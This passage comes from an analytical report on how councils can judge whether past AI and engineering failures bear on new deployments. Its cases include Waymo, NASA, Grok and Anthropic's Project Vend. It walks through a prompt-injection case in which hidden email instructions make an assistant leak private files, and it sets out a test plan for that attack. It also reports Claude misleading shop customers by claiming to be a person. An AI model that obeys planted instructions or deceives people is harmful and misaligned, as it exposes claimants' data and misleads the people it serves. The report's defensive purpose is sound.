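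This last rule is useful well outside the law. Supporters of a screening model often say that it differs from the failed ones because a person checks its flags. Amsterdam's pilot also had people checking flags, so supporters would have to explain what their checkers can do that Amsterdam's could not.

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to make these conventions exact. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO (1990) generated arguments in trade secret cases. It described each case by its legally relevant features, such as how far the owner had protected the secret and how many outsiders knew it. The program found the past cases that shared the most relevant features with the new one and cited the best of them for one side. It then generated a reply for the other side, which pointed out differences or cited a counterexample, and finished with a rebuttal. Before a vote, a council could ask its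 staff to prepare an argument in the same three steps.

The philosopher John Horty has studied how past decisions constrain later ones. In his "result model", a court must repeat an earlier result if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The "reason model" also uses the reason the earlier court gave. Suppose a regulator refused to license a screening tool. Its designers had trained it on old investigation files and its supplier had withheld test results, both of which counted against it. Caseworkers checked every flag, which counted in its favour. The regulator gave the training files as its reason. The table shows what each model would require if the regulator treated that refusal as binding.

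| New system | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Has all three features, and also keeps no activity logs | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| Old files and caseworker checks, but the supplier withheld nothing | Free to decide | Must refuse |
| Has all three features, and has also passed an independent audit | Free to decide | Free to decide |

In the first row, the new system is worse than the refused one and no better in any respect, so approving it would be inconsistent with the earlier refusal. In the second row, the case for refusal is weaker, but the regulator has already decided that the training files outweigh caseworker checks. In the third row, the audit is a reason the regulator has never weighed.

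The two models are harder to distinguish when features come in degrees. Horty found, to his surprise, that the reason model then collapsed into the result model, and *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a change to separate them again. If the regulator refused a model with a 10 percent error rate, the supplier of one with a 9.9 percent rate can say that nobody has ever weighed a rate that low. Any improvement, however small, then frees the new system from the precedent. People who defend new AI systems sometimes argue this way, but the argument is very weak as a forecast, because a model with a 9.9 percent error rate will do almost the same harm as one with a 10 percent rate.

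### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A council uses past failures to predict what will happen, whereas a court uses precedents to determine what the law is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent explains this difference by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to believe it was correct. A binding precedent has practical authority, meaning it partly determines what the law is. Common law courts must therefore follow some decisions they think were wrong, unless they have the power to overrule them.

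Another city's decision to withdraw a model does not bind the council. It is at most a reason to believe that the model performed badly, and the city may have misread its data or given in to political pressure. The council needs the evidence of how the model performed, which it can accept while disagreeing with the city's decision. A regulator's ruling also cannot make a model safe, whereas a court's ruling can settle an open legal question.

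Chance also matters more in forecasts. In the result model, a stronger case must receive at least as strict a decision. In a forecast, a new system with all the weaknesses of a failed one, and more, is probably at least as risky as the old one was, but it won't necessarily fail, because the earlier system might have failed partly through bad luck. The council still has to estimate how risky the old system was.

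Legal precedents come from disputes about the law, and the court has usually established the facts by then. With AI failures, people mostly disagree about what happened and why. A council that compares AI failures the way courts compare cases may spend its time on fine distinctions between two systems when nobody has properly investigated the earlier failure.

Fairness to suppliers gives regulators some reason to be consistent. If one supplier had to prove that its model worked on a representative sample of claims, a competitor with a similar model should probably have to do the same. But this fairness argument is not evidence about how likely either model is to fail.

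### How governments have used historical analogies

Officials have long used the past in this informal way, most visibly in foreign policy. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course for officials at Harvard, proposed some simple exercises in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, officials should sort what they think about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone mentions a past case, they should write down how it resembles the present one and how it differs.

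One of Neustadt and May's examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner counted among their four false alarms. After an outbreak at an army base, officials thought of the influenza pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic came. At a meeting of advisers, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked what new evidence would change their minds about mass vaccination. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" about any important presumption.

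Officials who list the similarities and differences between two cases may be tempted to go back to counting them. The exercise works better if they also write down how each one could affect the outcome, and cross out those whose effect they can't explain.

There is good historical evidence that leaders need some such discipline. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that historical analogies shaped the decision itself and were not just used to justify it afterward, as some had suspected. The Korean War, he argued, had the most influence. Judging by that war, the United States could successfully defend South Vietnam, but attacking the North too hard might bring China in, as it had in Korea. That fits the large but limited war that President Lyndon Johnson chose.

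Officials knew about the differences. In 1964, George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memo explaining why South Vietnam was not another South Korea. South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had weak governments and a guerrilla war. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong links this to psychological research suggesting that people choose analogies for their surface likeness and then keep them despite contrary evidence.

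Khong studied one set of decisions, those about the Vietnam War, which we remember partly because the war went badly, so his book cannot show how often leaders use analogies well. Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and deny that an earlier failure resembles their own plans. But the Vietnam case suggests that listing the differences between two cases is not enough if nobody has to act on the list.

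### An example: an assistant that reads the public's email

Suppose a city wants an AI assistant that reads emails from benefit claimants, looks up their files and sends replies. Critics cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. Supporters answer that the city's assistant has a different supplier, model and job, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw.

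The failure needed four steps, and the city can compare the two systems at each of them.

| Step | Copilot | The city's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text reaches the assistant | Yes, by email | Yes, anyone can write to the city |
| The assistant obeys instructions in that text | Yes, before the fix | Unclear |
| It has access to private information | Yes | Yes, including claimants' files |
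| The information can get out | Yes, without the user knowing | Yes, because it sends its own replies |

The differences in supplier and model matter only at the second step, where they might make the assistant less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. The difference in job doesn't matter at the first step, and may make things worse at the third if the assistant can open any claimant's file. Microsoft's fix doesn't help the city much, because fixing one product does not protect another and the public record doesn't explain how the fix works.

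The two systems are most likely to differ at the second step, so the city should test it. Staff could set up a copy of the assistant with invented claimants and send it emails with hidden instructions. If it reveals a file, the precedent clearly applies. A test in which it reveals nothing is less reassuring than a clean trial of a screening model, because the rule of three holds only if future cases are like those in the trial, and an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one works.

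The city can also change a step instead of testing it. Ezell and colleagues point out that different causes of a failure suggest remedies to different people. A developer can improve how the system filters incoming text, while the deployer can limit what the system can reach. They list access to more tools than a task requires as a separate cause of incidents. If the city's assistant could open only the file of a claimant whose identity the city had already checked, a hidden instruction could not make it reveal anyone else's. That would be a critical difference, even if the assistant obeyed every email it received. To rely on this difference, the city would have to make sure that software outside the model enforces the limit and that nobody can pass the identity check by impersonating someone else.

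## When does the defence that circumstances were different hold?

Supporters of the city's email assistant could list several real differences from Copilot, but most would not stop a hidden instruction. Operators of hazardous plants make similar arguments about accidents at other sites, and safety researchers have studied cases where those arguments proved wrong.

### A fire that "couldn't happen here"

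Cook and Woods describe in *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006) how people reviewing an accident elsewhere focus on the differences, real or imagined, between that place and their own, and so find little to learn from it. Their example is a chemical fire at a large high-technology factory. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) recounts the fire in detail.

The fire broke out during maintenance on a machine in the factory's clean room. Safety systems put it out automatically and nobody was hurt, but it may have cost more than a million dollars. The company then searched its files and found that a very similar fire had broken out earlier that year at one of its plants abroad.

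The factory's safety staff had heard about the earlier fire informally as soon as it happened. They noted that the other plant was in a different country, had a slightly different model of the machine and used different systems to contain fires, and decided that it "couldn't happen here". Operators had also heard about the fire, and assumed that the workers abroad were less skilled and careful than themselves. After the second fire, people on other shifts said the same about the colleagues involved. Woods and colleagues found no evidence of such differences, and one of those workers was among the more skilled.

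The three differences the safety staff noted were all real. The difference in country had no obvious bearing on whether a machine would catch fire, and containment systems act only after a fire has started. The difference in machine model could have mattered, but the staff did not review their own factory's hazards to find out.

The company's investigators recommended sending out accident reports faster, which would not have helped people who already knew about the first fire. An outside review found broader problems. The factory required maintenance staff to work in pairs so that one could watch the other, but some steps put them on opposite sides of the machine, where neither could see what the other was doing. One manager also noticed that the strict rules for handling flammable chemicals did not apply inside the machine. Extending them would have meant clearing out the chemical before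 maintenance, which could have prevented either fire, regardless of the country or machine model.

A single case cannot show how often people wrongly dismiss an accident elsewhere. Cook and Woods studied the first fire after the second had shown it was relevant. A large company presumably circulates many reports that never match anything at a given site, so staff have to set most of them aside. The safety staff were wrong to dismiss the first fire without checking whether the differences mattered.

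*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA), lists failures to learn from others in the nuclear industry. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had precursors at a Swiss plant in 1974 and an American one in 1977. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator had not adopted a safety mechanism that was common in American and European plants and could have kept the accident from escalating. These examples show that people missed lessons, but not that they missed them because they dwelt on differences in circumstances.

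ESReDA treats an unexplained "that couldn't happen to us" as a warning sign. *Could It Happen Here* (2017), a column from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, lists "it couldn't happen here" as one answer managers might give the public, but advises them to explain why and to say "much safer" rather than simply "safe". ESReDA also suggests asking whether staff can name a recent incident at another site that led them to change something. If a city has reviewed ten failures elsewhere and found them all irrelevant, its council has reason to doubt the city's judgment of the next one.

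### What persisted at NASA

An organisation can also argue that it has changed since its own earlier failure. NASA had good grounds for this argument after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because it had replaced managers, reorganised its safety work and reviewed every problem it was tracking. The loss of Columbia in 2003 also had a different physical cause. Foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing, whereas Challenger was lost when a seal failed in a booster rocket.

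But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had treated the two problems in much the same way. The shuttle's designers had not expected eroded seals or serious damage from foam. When each problem first appeared, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. They then came to see further cases as normal, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the normalisation of deviance. Before Challenger, NASA also took confidence from 24 launches without a loss. By the method used earlier for the council's trials, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12 percent.

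Engineers used a version of the different-circumstances defence before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In January 1985, NASA launched a shuttle that had stood on the pad through three exceptionally cold nights, and hot gas eroded one seal and reached its backup. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals but gave the work low priority, partly because they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. A year later, on the eve of the Challenger launch, it was cold again and they still had no data. In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck a booster, and engineers again reasoned that a hit of that size was unlikely to recur. Columbia's last launch came two flights later. Temperature was relevant to the risk, but NASA had no reason to count on warm weather for every launch.

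The board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Vaughan traces what happened to the reforms.

| Reform after Challenger | What had become of it by the time of Columbia |
|---|---|
| Managers behind the flawed decisions moved or retired | Later managers accepted falling foam much as earlier ones had accepted eroded seals |
| NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters | It lacked direct authority over the centres' safety offices, whose money came from the activities they oversaw |
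| NASA hired more safety staff | Budget cuts reduced their number, and contractors took over more of the work |
| NASA began recording all anomalies to spot trends | The analysis of trends deteriorated |
| NASA promised to treat the shuttle as experimental | Successful flights and the demands of the space station revived the belief that it was routine |

According to Vaughan, NASA believed its many changes had made it a completely different agency. Many staff saw no parallels between the Columbia and Challenger accidents, even while the Columbia investigation board was publicising them. Vaughan had worked on the board's staff, so her chapter is not an independent check on its findings. She also warns that any mistakes the reforms prevented are hard to see in hindsight. Still, the reforms illustrate why a list of changes is weak evidence that circumstances are different, because some never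 took effect as intended and others wore off.

### How to test a claimed difference

A difference in circumstances weakens a past failure as evidence only if it affects how that failure came about. Someone also has to verify that the difference exists in practice, and keep checking that it lasts. Even a real and lasting difference may create new ways to fail. Supporters of a deployment who use this defence should also be willing to discount past successes that happened in different circumstances.

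This willingness can change a decision. In the earlier example of case-based decision theory, a council gave deployment a value of −2.2. One city had done badly with a screening model (−10, similarity 0.6) and two had done well (+4 at 0.5 and +6 at 0.3). Supporters could raise the total to +0.8 by halving the first city's similarity. But if their reason is that the first city used an older model, and the other two cities used that model too, the council should halve all three similarities. The total is then −3 + 1 + 0.9 = −1.1, so the old cases still count against deployment, though less strongly.

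It can be reasonable to discount past failures while still counting past successes. If engineers have replaced a faulty part and changed nothing else, results from cities where that part never caused trouble are still useful evidence. Supporters who want to count only the successes should be able to give a reason of this kind.

### Another task, population or group of users

Suppose a supplier's model failed at choosing whom to investigate for fraud, and the supplier now offers it for sorting claimants' letters by subject. The old failure is less relevant if the model failed because fraud is hard to predict. The change of task makes little difference if the model failed because it misread scanned documents, since it will have to read scanned letters too. The city can test the model on old letters that staff have already sorted. It should also look for failures that the old task could not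 have produced. For example, the model might file an appeal as a general enquiry, so that the claimant misses a deadline.

A different population can raise the error rate as well as lower it, as in the earlier calculation for claimants with irregular wages. A city that uses this defence therefore needs to run the model on its own claimants' files. If it dismisses another city's failure because the claimants were different, it should not then cite a success in a third city whose claimants are just as different.

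Supporters may also say that their staff are more skilled than the people who used the failed system. That is relevant if the failure depended on someone misusing the system or accepting a bad result. But at the factory, operators blamed less skilled workers without any evidence. The operators also had less relevant experience than their years on the job might suggest. Fires involving this chemical were once common, but better precautions had made them so rare that many operators had never seen one. Most people who remembered them had become managers.

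A city that relies on experienced caseworkers should likewise ask whether they have ever dealt with the failure in question. It can give them files that contain known false flags and count how many they catch. The city may also create a new risk if it trusts them enough to drop other checks. And if it thinks skilled users make that much difference, it should give less weight to successes in places whose users were more skilled than its own.

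### Smaller scale

A smaller deployment limits the total harm but usually leaves each person's risk unchanged. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of claimants will wrongly flag 20,000 people in a national system with two million claimants and 20 in a city with 2,000. Starting small may still be sensible, because 20 mistakes are easier to correct than 20,000.

Scale affects the error rate itself if the earlier failure came from volume, for example because caseworkers had too many flags to read. In that case, the city should compare the number of flags per caseworker, since one caseworker with 50 flags a week has the same workload as ten sharing 500.

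Faults can also go unnoticed in a small deployment. Suppose a model mishandles a type of pension that appears in one claim in 1,000. The national system would process about 2,000 such claims and the city's system about two, so the city could easily miss the pattern.

A supplier might argue that a national failure has no bearing on a small pilot, then a year later cite the pilot's success as a reason to expand nationally. If the difference in scale weakens the first comparison, it probably weakens the second too. A council that approves a system because it is small should therefore write a size limit into the approval and reconsider the earlier failure before raising that limit.

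### New rules or staff

New rules are relevant if the old ones allowed the failure, but someone has to check that staff follow them. A 2013 study of Swedish railways, which ESReDA cites, found that almost one in five recommendations from the accident investigation board led to no corrective action. Interviewees said that some recommendations were vague and that others fell outside the recipients' powers. ESReDA adds that even when an organisation acts on a recommendation, it should check whether the action fixed the problem. This can be difficult if other things changed at the same time.

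For a city with a new review panel, the equivalent questions are whether the panel can stop the system and whether it depends on funding from the department that wants to keep the system running. NASA's new safety office would have done badly on both questions.

A new rule can also create a new way to fail. After Challenger, NASA began sorting anomalies into those within its experience, which it called "in-family", and those outside it, to draw attention to unfamiliar problems. But NASA classed foam strikes as familiar, so they received less attention. A city could make the same mistake if it told caseworkers to concentrate on unusual flags and the model's most common error looked routine.

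New staff may bring better judgment, but they face the same budgets and deadlines as the people they replaced. The Columbia board held individuals accountable, but it did not think that NASA could solve its problems just by retiring or transferring people. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board also had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". If a department says a new director has made its old failures irrelevant, it should also stop citing its achievements under the previous director.

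### Newer models

The defence is strongest when a system failed because it lacked ability, since AI systems can improve very quickly. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 freelance projects from 23 fields and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on less than 3 percent of the projects, but that result applies to the agents available in 2025, and later ones need a new test.

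Suppose a city tried one of those agents and dropped it because it could complete almost none of the work. If a newer agent can complete half of the same tasks a year later, the old trial is a very poor guide to what the new agent can do. Critics who still cited the trial would be ignoring a difference that matters, which is the opposite of the mistake the factory's safety staff made.

This version of the defence is also easy to test. The city can give the new model the tasks the old one failed, along with some new ones. It should test the exact model it plans to use, since another model's score may not carry over.

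A new version of a model can be worse in some respects than the one it replaces, as happened when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. So a supplier that dismisses a failure because it involved an older version should not rely on that version's safety audit either.

A newer model could also give more correct answers than an older one and still give more wrong ones, if it guesses more often instead of responding that it doesn't have the answer. A claimant who acts on a wrong guess may end up worse off than one who is told to ask a caseworker.

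Suppose a city's old assistant can reliably answer 40 percent of questions and guesses wrongly on 10 percent of the rest, so it gets 6 percent of all questions wrong. If its replacement can reliably answer 70 percent but guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, it will get 18 percent wrong, three times as many. If the old assistant failed by inventing benefit rules, the city should count how many wrong answers the new one gives to claimants' real questions.

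People may also give a more capable system more to do. An agent that could barely complete a task would probably have had little access to claimants' files. If a better agent can open files and send letters by itself, the city may have removed the old failure but made a more serious one possible.

### Failures of ability and failures of institutions

Better models help much less with failures caused by the institution using them. The institution may have an incentive to flag too many people, keep inaccurate records, or give people no way to appeal. These problems can persist for years while the models improve.

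Suppose the council traces the 20 errors in its pilot of 200 cases. In 12 of them, the model misread a payslip. In the other eight, it read everything correctly, but the city's wage records were out of date. A new model that makes 90 percent fewer reading errors would cut the expected errors from 20 to 9.2, or from 10 to 4.6 percent of cases. Even a model that never misread anything would be wrong in 4 percent of cases if the records stayed the same.

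Which of the two kinds a failure belongs to can change as models improve. A more capable model might detect that a wage record contradicts a payslip and flag the case for a caseworker to check. But it would need access to both documents, and the city would need to give caseworkers time to review the flagged cases.

The lack of an appeal route can make the harm from a wrong flag last much longer, even though it does not cause the flag. Suppose an old model wrongly stops 100 people's payments, and an appeals office restores each one after two weeks. Together they lose 200 weeks of payments. Now suppose a new model makes only ten such mistakes, but the city has closed the appeals office and each mistake takes 40 weeks to correct. Those ten people lose 400 weeks of payments in total, so the harm doubles even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

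When the problem is incentives, a more capable model may even make it worse. A supplier that earns a fee for every overpayment it recovers has a reason to pursue doubtful cases, and a more capable model could help it find more of them. The council would have to change the contract to remove that reason.

Similar habits at NASA contributed to the loss of two shuttles, although different parts failed. This is good evidence that an institutional problem can outlast a technical one, but it is less clear how far this applies to AI developers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares them with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but acknowledges that it has no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have left AI companies, and companies have revised their safety policies, but the paper notes that both could also happen in organisations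 that were learning under difficult conditions. It can also be hard to tell a worrying anomaly from an AI system's normal behaviour. The comparison is a good reason to ask how a developer handles anomalies, but it does not show that the developer handles them as NASA did.

### When the defence succeeds

To show that an earlier failure no longer applies, supporters need to know what caused it. Some organisations never identify the cause. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified responses to AI incidents, applied 288 labels to responses in which organisations denied harm, rejected responsibility or refused to act. A company that still says nothing went wrong cannot easily claim to have removed the cause.

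If the cause of the earlier failure is known, supporters of the present system need to show that it lacks that cause, or that something now reliably stops the cause from doing harm. They should test this under realistic conditions on the system the institution will use, and look for new failures that the change could introduce. If the cause is unknown, they cannot make this argument, and the present system needs its own record, long enough to support the error rate they claim.

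The difference in circumstances also has to last. A limit that software enforces is usually easier to rely on than a promise that staff will be careful, though someone can still change the software. If the defence depends on staffing, workload or scale, the institution should keep measuring that factor and decide in advance how to respond if it changes.

The defence can also succeed against only part of a precedent. Suppose the council's new model correctly reads 11 of the 12 payslips that the old one misread, and does equally well on a large set of new payslips. Supporters have then shown that the new model avoids most of the reading errors, but not that it avoids the eight errors that came from outdated wage records. The council could reasonably approve the model for claimants whose records staff have checked in the past month, and not use it for anyone else until the city has updated their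 records.

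## What happened when failed systems were repaired and used again?

When a repaired system goes back into use, its later record can show whether the repair worked. To judge a past repair, we need to know what failed, what the maker changed, what evidence the maker offered at the time, and how the system performed afterwards. The table covers these points for five cases.

| System | Failure | Claimed repair | Evidence offered at the time | Later record |
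|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Drove past stopped school buses | Software update | Internal tests, and a claim to outperform human drivers | Violations continued for months; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Grok, a chatbot | Extremist posts, then sexualised images of real people | New checks, then new limits | Explanations, promises and published instructions | New failures with different causes |
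| Claude running a shop | Lost money | Newer models, better tools and a supervising agent | None needed, since it was an experiment | Losses mostly stopped, but people could still trick it |
| Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine | Massive overdoses | Changes to a position sensor | A calculated 100,000-fold improvement | Four more known overdoses |
| Face analysis software | Misclassified darker-skinned women | New versions | The companies' own tests | Outside researchers measured large improvements |

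### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its taxis predicted other vehicles' movements. The taxis already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation and dates the first known event to 22 September.

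*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that the agency opened an inquiry on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

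The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses, so it could count violations itself. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when the district says Waymo wrote that updates were in place to resolve the problem. In one of the five, a taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the morning and afternoon bus hours. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

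Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the taxis involved in those five violations may still have been running the old software. That makes the violations weaker evidence that the update failed. They are better evidence that the letter was misleading, since it had led the district to believe that the repair was already in place. Anyone who receives such a letter should ask when the last vehicle will have the update, and count violations from that day.

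The violations continued after that day. On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school bus hours, had a suitable fix, and would file a recall. The school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). A few days later, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo believed the update had made its taxis better than human drivers around stopped school buses.

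The district also helped Waymo test its taxis. In early December it provided seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying two or three more violations followed. A parking-lot session can show how a car responds to different buses and lights, but it leaves out most of what happens on a busy street.

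Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. All 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the November software, so the recall formally recorded an existing repair. The report also suggests that the repair was narrow. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The district may not yet have issued citations for some of those violations, but others may have had a different cause, which the update would not have fixed.

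A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo taxi met a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The taxi drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Four other cars had already gone past, and there was no crash.

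In the autumn, the taxis had driven on because of a faulty calculation. Even a perfect repair of that fault would probably not have prevented the January incident, in which the taxi stopped and sent a request for help, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which may include how Waymo presented the question or what the assistant could see.

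By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the Austin count is too small to show whether it had. The count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January. If holidays left about five weeks of school in that period, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight violations. Even at that rate, though, chance would produce five or fewer about one time in four.

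### Were the taxis worse than human drivers?

Waymo claims that its taxis outperform human drivers. That is a separate question from whether a repair ended the violations, because repaired taxis can still commit some violations and be safer than the cars around them. Koopman disagreed with the company in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that the taxis were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school bus rules.

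The Austin district has issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.34 percent of the total. Assuming both counts cover the same months, the taxis did worse than average if they made up less than 0.34 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and better if they made up more. Neither Waymo nor Koopman gave the taxis' share of those vehicles, so their disagreement is unresolved.

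A district police official also compared the taxis with human drivers, noting that about 98 percent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. However, a fleet of taxis meets far more buses than one driver does, so even a careful fleet would probably collect several citations. The comparison is more useful for understanding repair, because a person who is fined can start stopping for buses the next day, while every taxi in a fleet may repeat the same mistake until engineers find its cause.

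### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the update, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to assess whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified in its earlier inquiry happened after 17 November 2025. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the violations. It may still have made them less frequent, because the later count covers a much longer period. Suppose the taxis illegally passed ten buses a month in the two months before the update was complete, and three a month in the nine school months that followed. There would be 20 incidents before and 27 after, even though the rate fell by 70 percent. A growing fleet could also raise the later count, even if each taxi committed fewer violations.

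NHTSA probably also knows of many incidents that the public counts leave out. In Austin, 19 of the 24 violations reported by mid-January had happened by 20 November, so those figures alone would suggest that most violations came before the repair or within days of it. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Outsiders cannot calculate how much the rate changed without that total, the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the taxis met.

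Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is good evidence of a later improvement, at least in Austin, where the cameras would probably have recorded any violations. If the taxis had still been getting one citation every two weeks on average, we would expect about ten over 20 weeks of school, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 20,000. This reasoning holds only if the taxis met about as many buses as before, since Waymo could also have avoided citations by keeping them away from bus routes. In cities without such cameras, a lack of citations is much weaker evidence. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a taxi break the law.

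The March date also bears on Waymo's 2025 claim about its repair. If violations continued into the winter and stopped in the spring, the November update probably did not stop them. The taxis may be much safer around school buses now, but the claim may still have been wrong. In early December 2026, the query was still open, and NHTSA had not found the repair inadequate.

Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company the next time it says a fault is fixed. The district in Austin didn't have to trust Waymo, because it had its own cameras and could publish its own count, but it had much less power to act on what it found. Koopman points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or kept the cars away from buses while it worked on the problem.

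### Grok

Waymo's critics could count the same kind of violation before and after the repair. But Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, kept failing in different ways.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every question. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

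Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it repeated extremist views from other users. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

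The safeguards added to Grok in May did little to prevent the failure in July. A check on who can edit the prompt can stop a rogue employee, but it may miss an authorised update that has an unexpected effect. Monitoring might have shortened the episode, but it still lasted 16 hours, which is a long time for a chatbot that answers in public. Publishing the prompts was more useful to outsiders, who could read at least some of Grok's instructions and compare versions.

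The next major failure began in late December 2025, when people on X started using Grok to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. In January 2026, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after these changes reported that it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when told that the people in the photos had not consented.

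In each of these three Grok failures, a change or a new feature reached the public before anyone had stopped it from producing obviously unacceptable results. A supporter of Grok could say, with some truth, that the failures had different causes and that xAI dealt with each one. Removing a bad instruction probably does stop the behaviour it caused, but none of the repairs addressed the lack of safeguards before release. A better response would have been to test every change on a large set of hostile requests before releasing it, and to publish how often Grok failed. xAI explained what had gone wrong and what it would do, but its explanations did not include failure rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders had little way to tell whether the repairs had worked until the next incident.

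### Project Vend

Anthropic was much more open about one of its own failures, although the stakes were much lower. In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have Anthropic's AI model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shop lost money. Claude sold goods for less than they cost, let people talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. For a short time it also claimed to be a person who would make deliveries.

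For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team used newer versions of Claude and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a customer database, improved web search and a stock system that showed what each item had cost. They also added a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep the shopkeeper to its financial goals. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared.

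The supervising agent seems to have contributed little to the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it was introduced, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic judged that the agent had not helped much and attributed more of the improvement to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. A supervisor built on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper is likely to share its weaknesses, including a tendency to please customers when it should refuse them.

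Like the council with its new model and panel, Anthropic made several changes in the same period, so its judgment about which changes worked is only an informed opinion. Anthropic could have learned more by running two shops with the same model and tools and giving only one of them a supervisor.

The improvement also depended on the customers. The second-phase shopkeeper was willing to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also offered a customer a security job at less than California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000. A profit made from mostly friendly colleagues is weak evidence of how the shop would do with customers who want to cheat it. A city that tests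 a repaired assistant on its own staff could likewise overestimate how well it will work with the public.

### Therac-25

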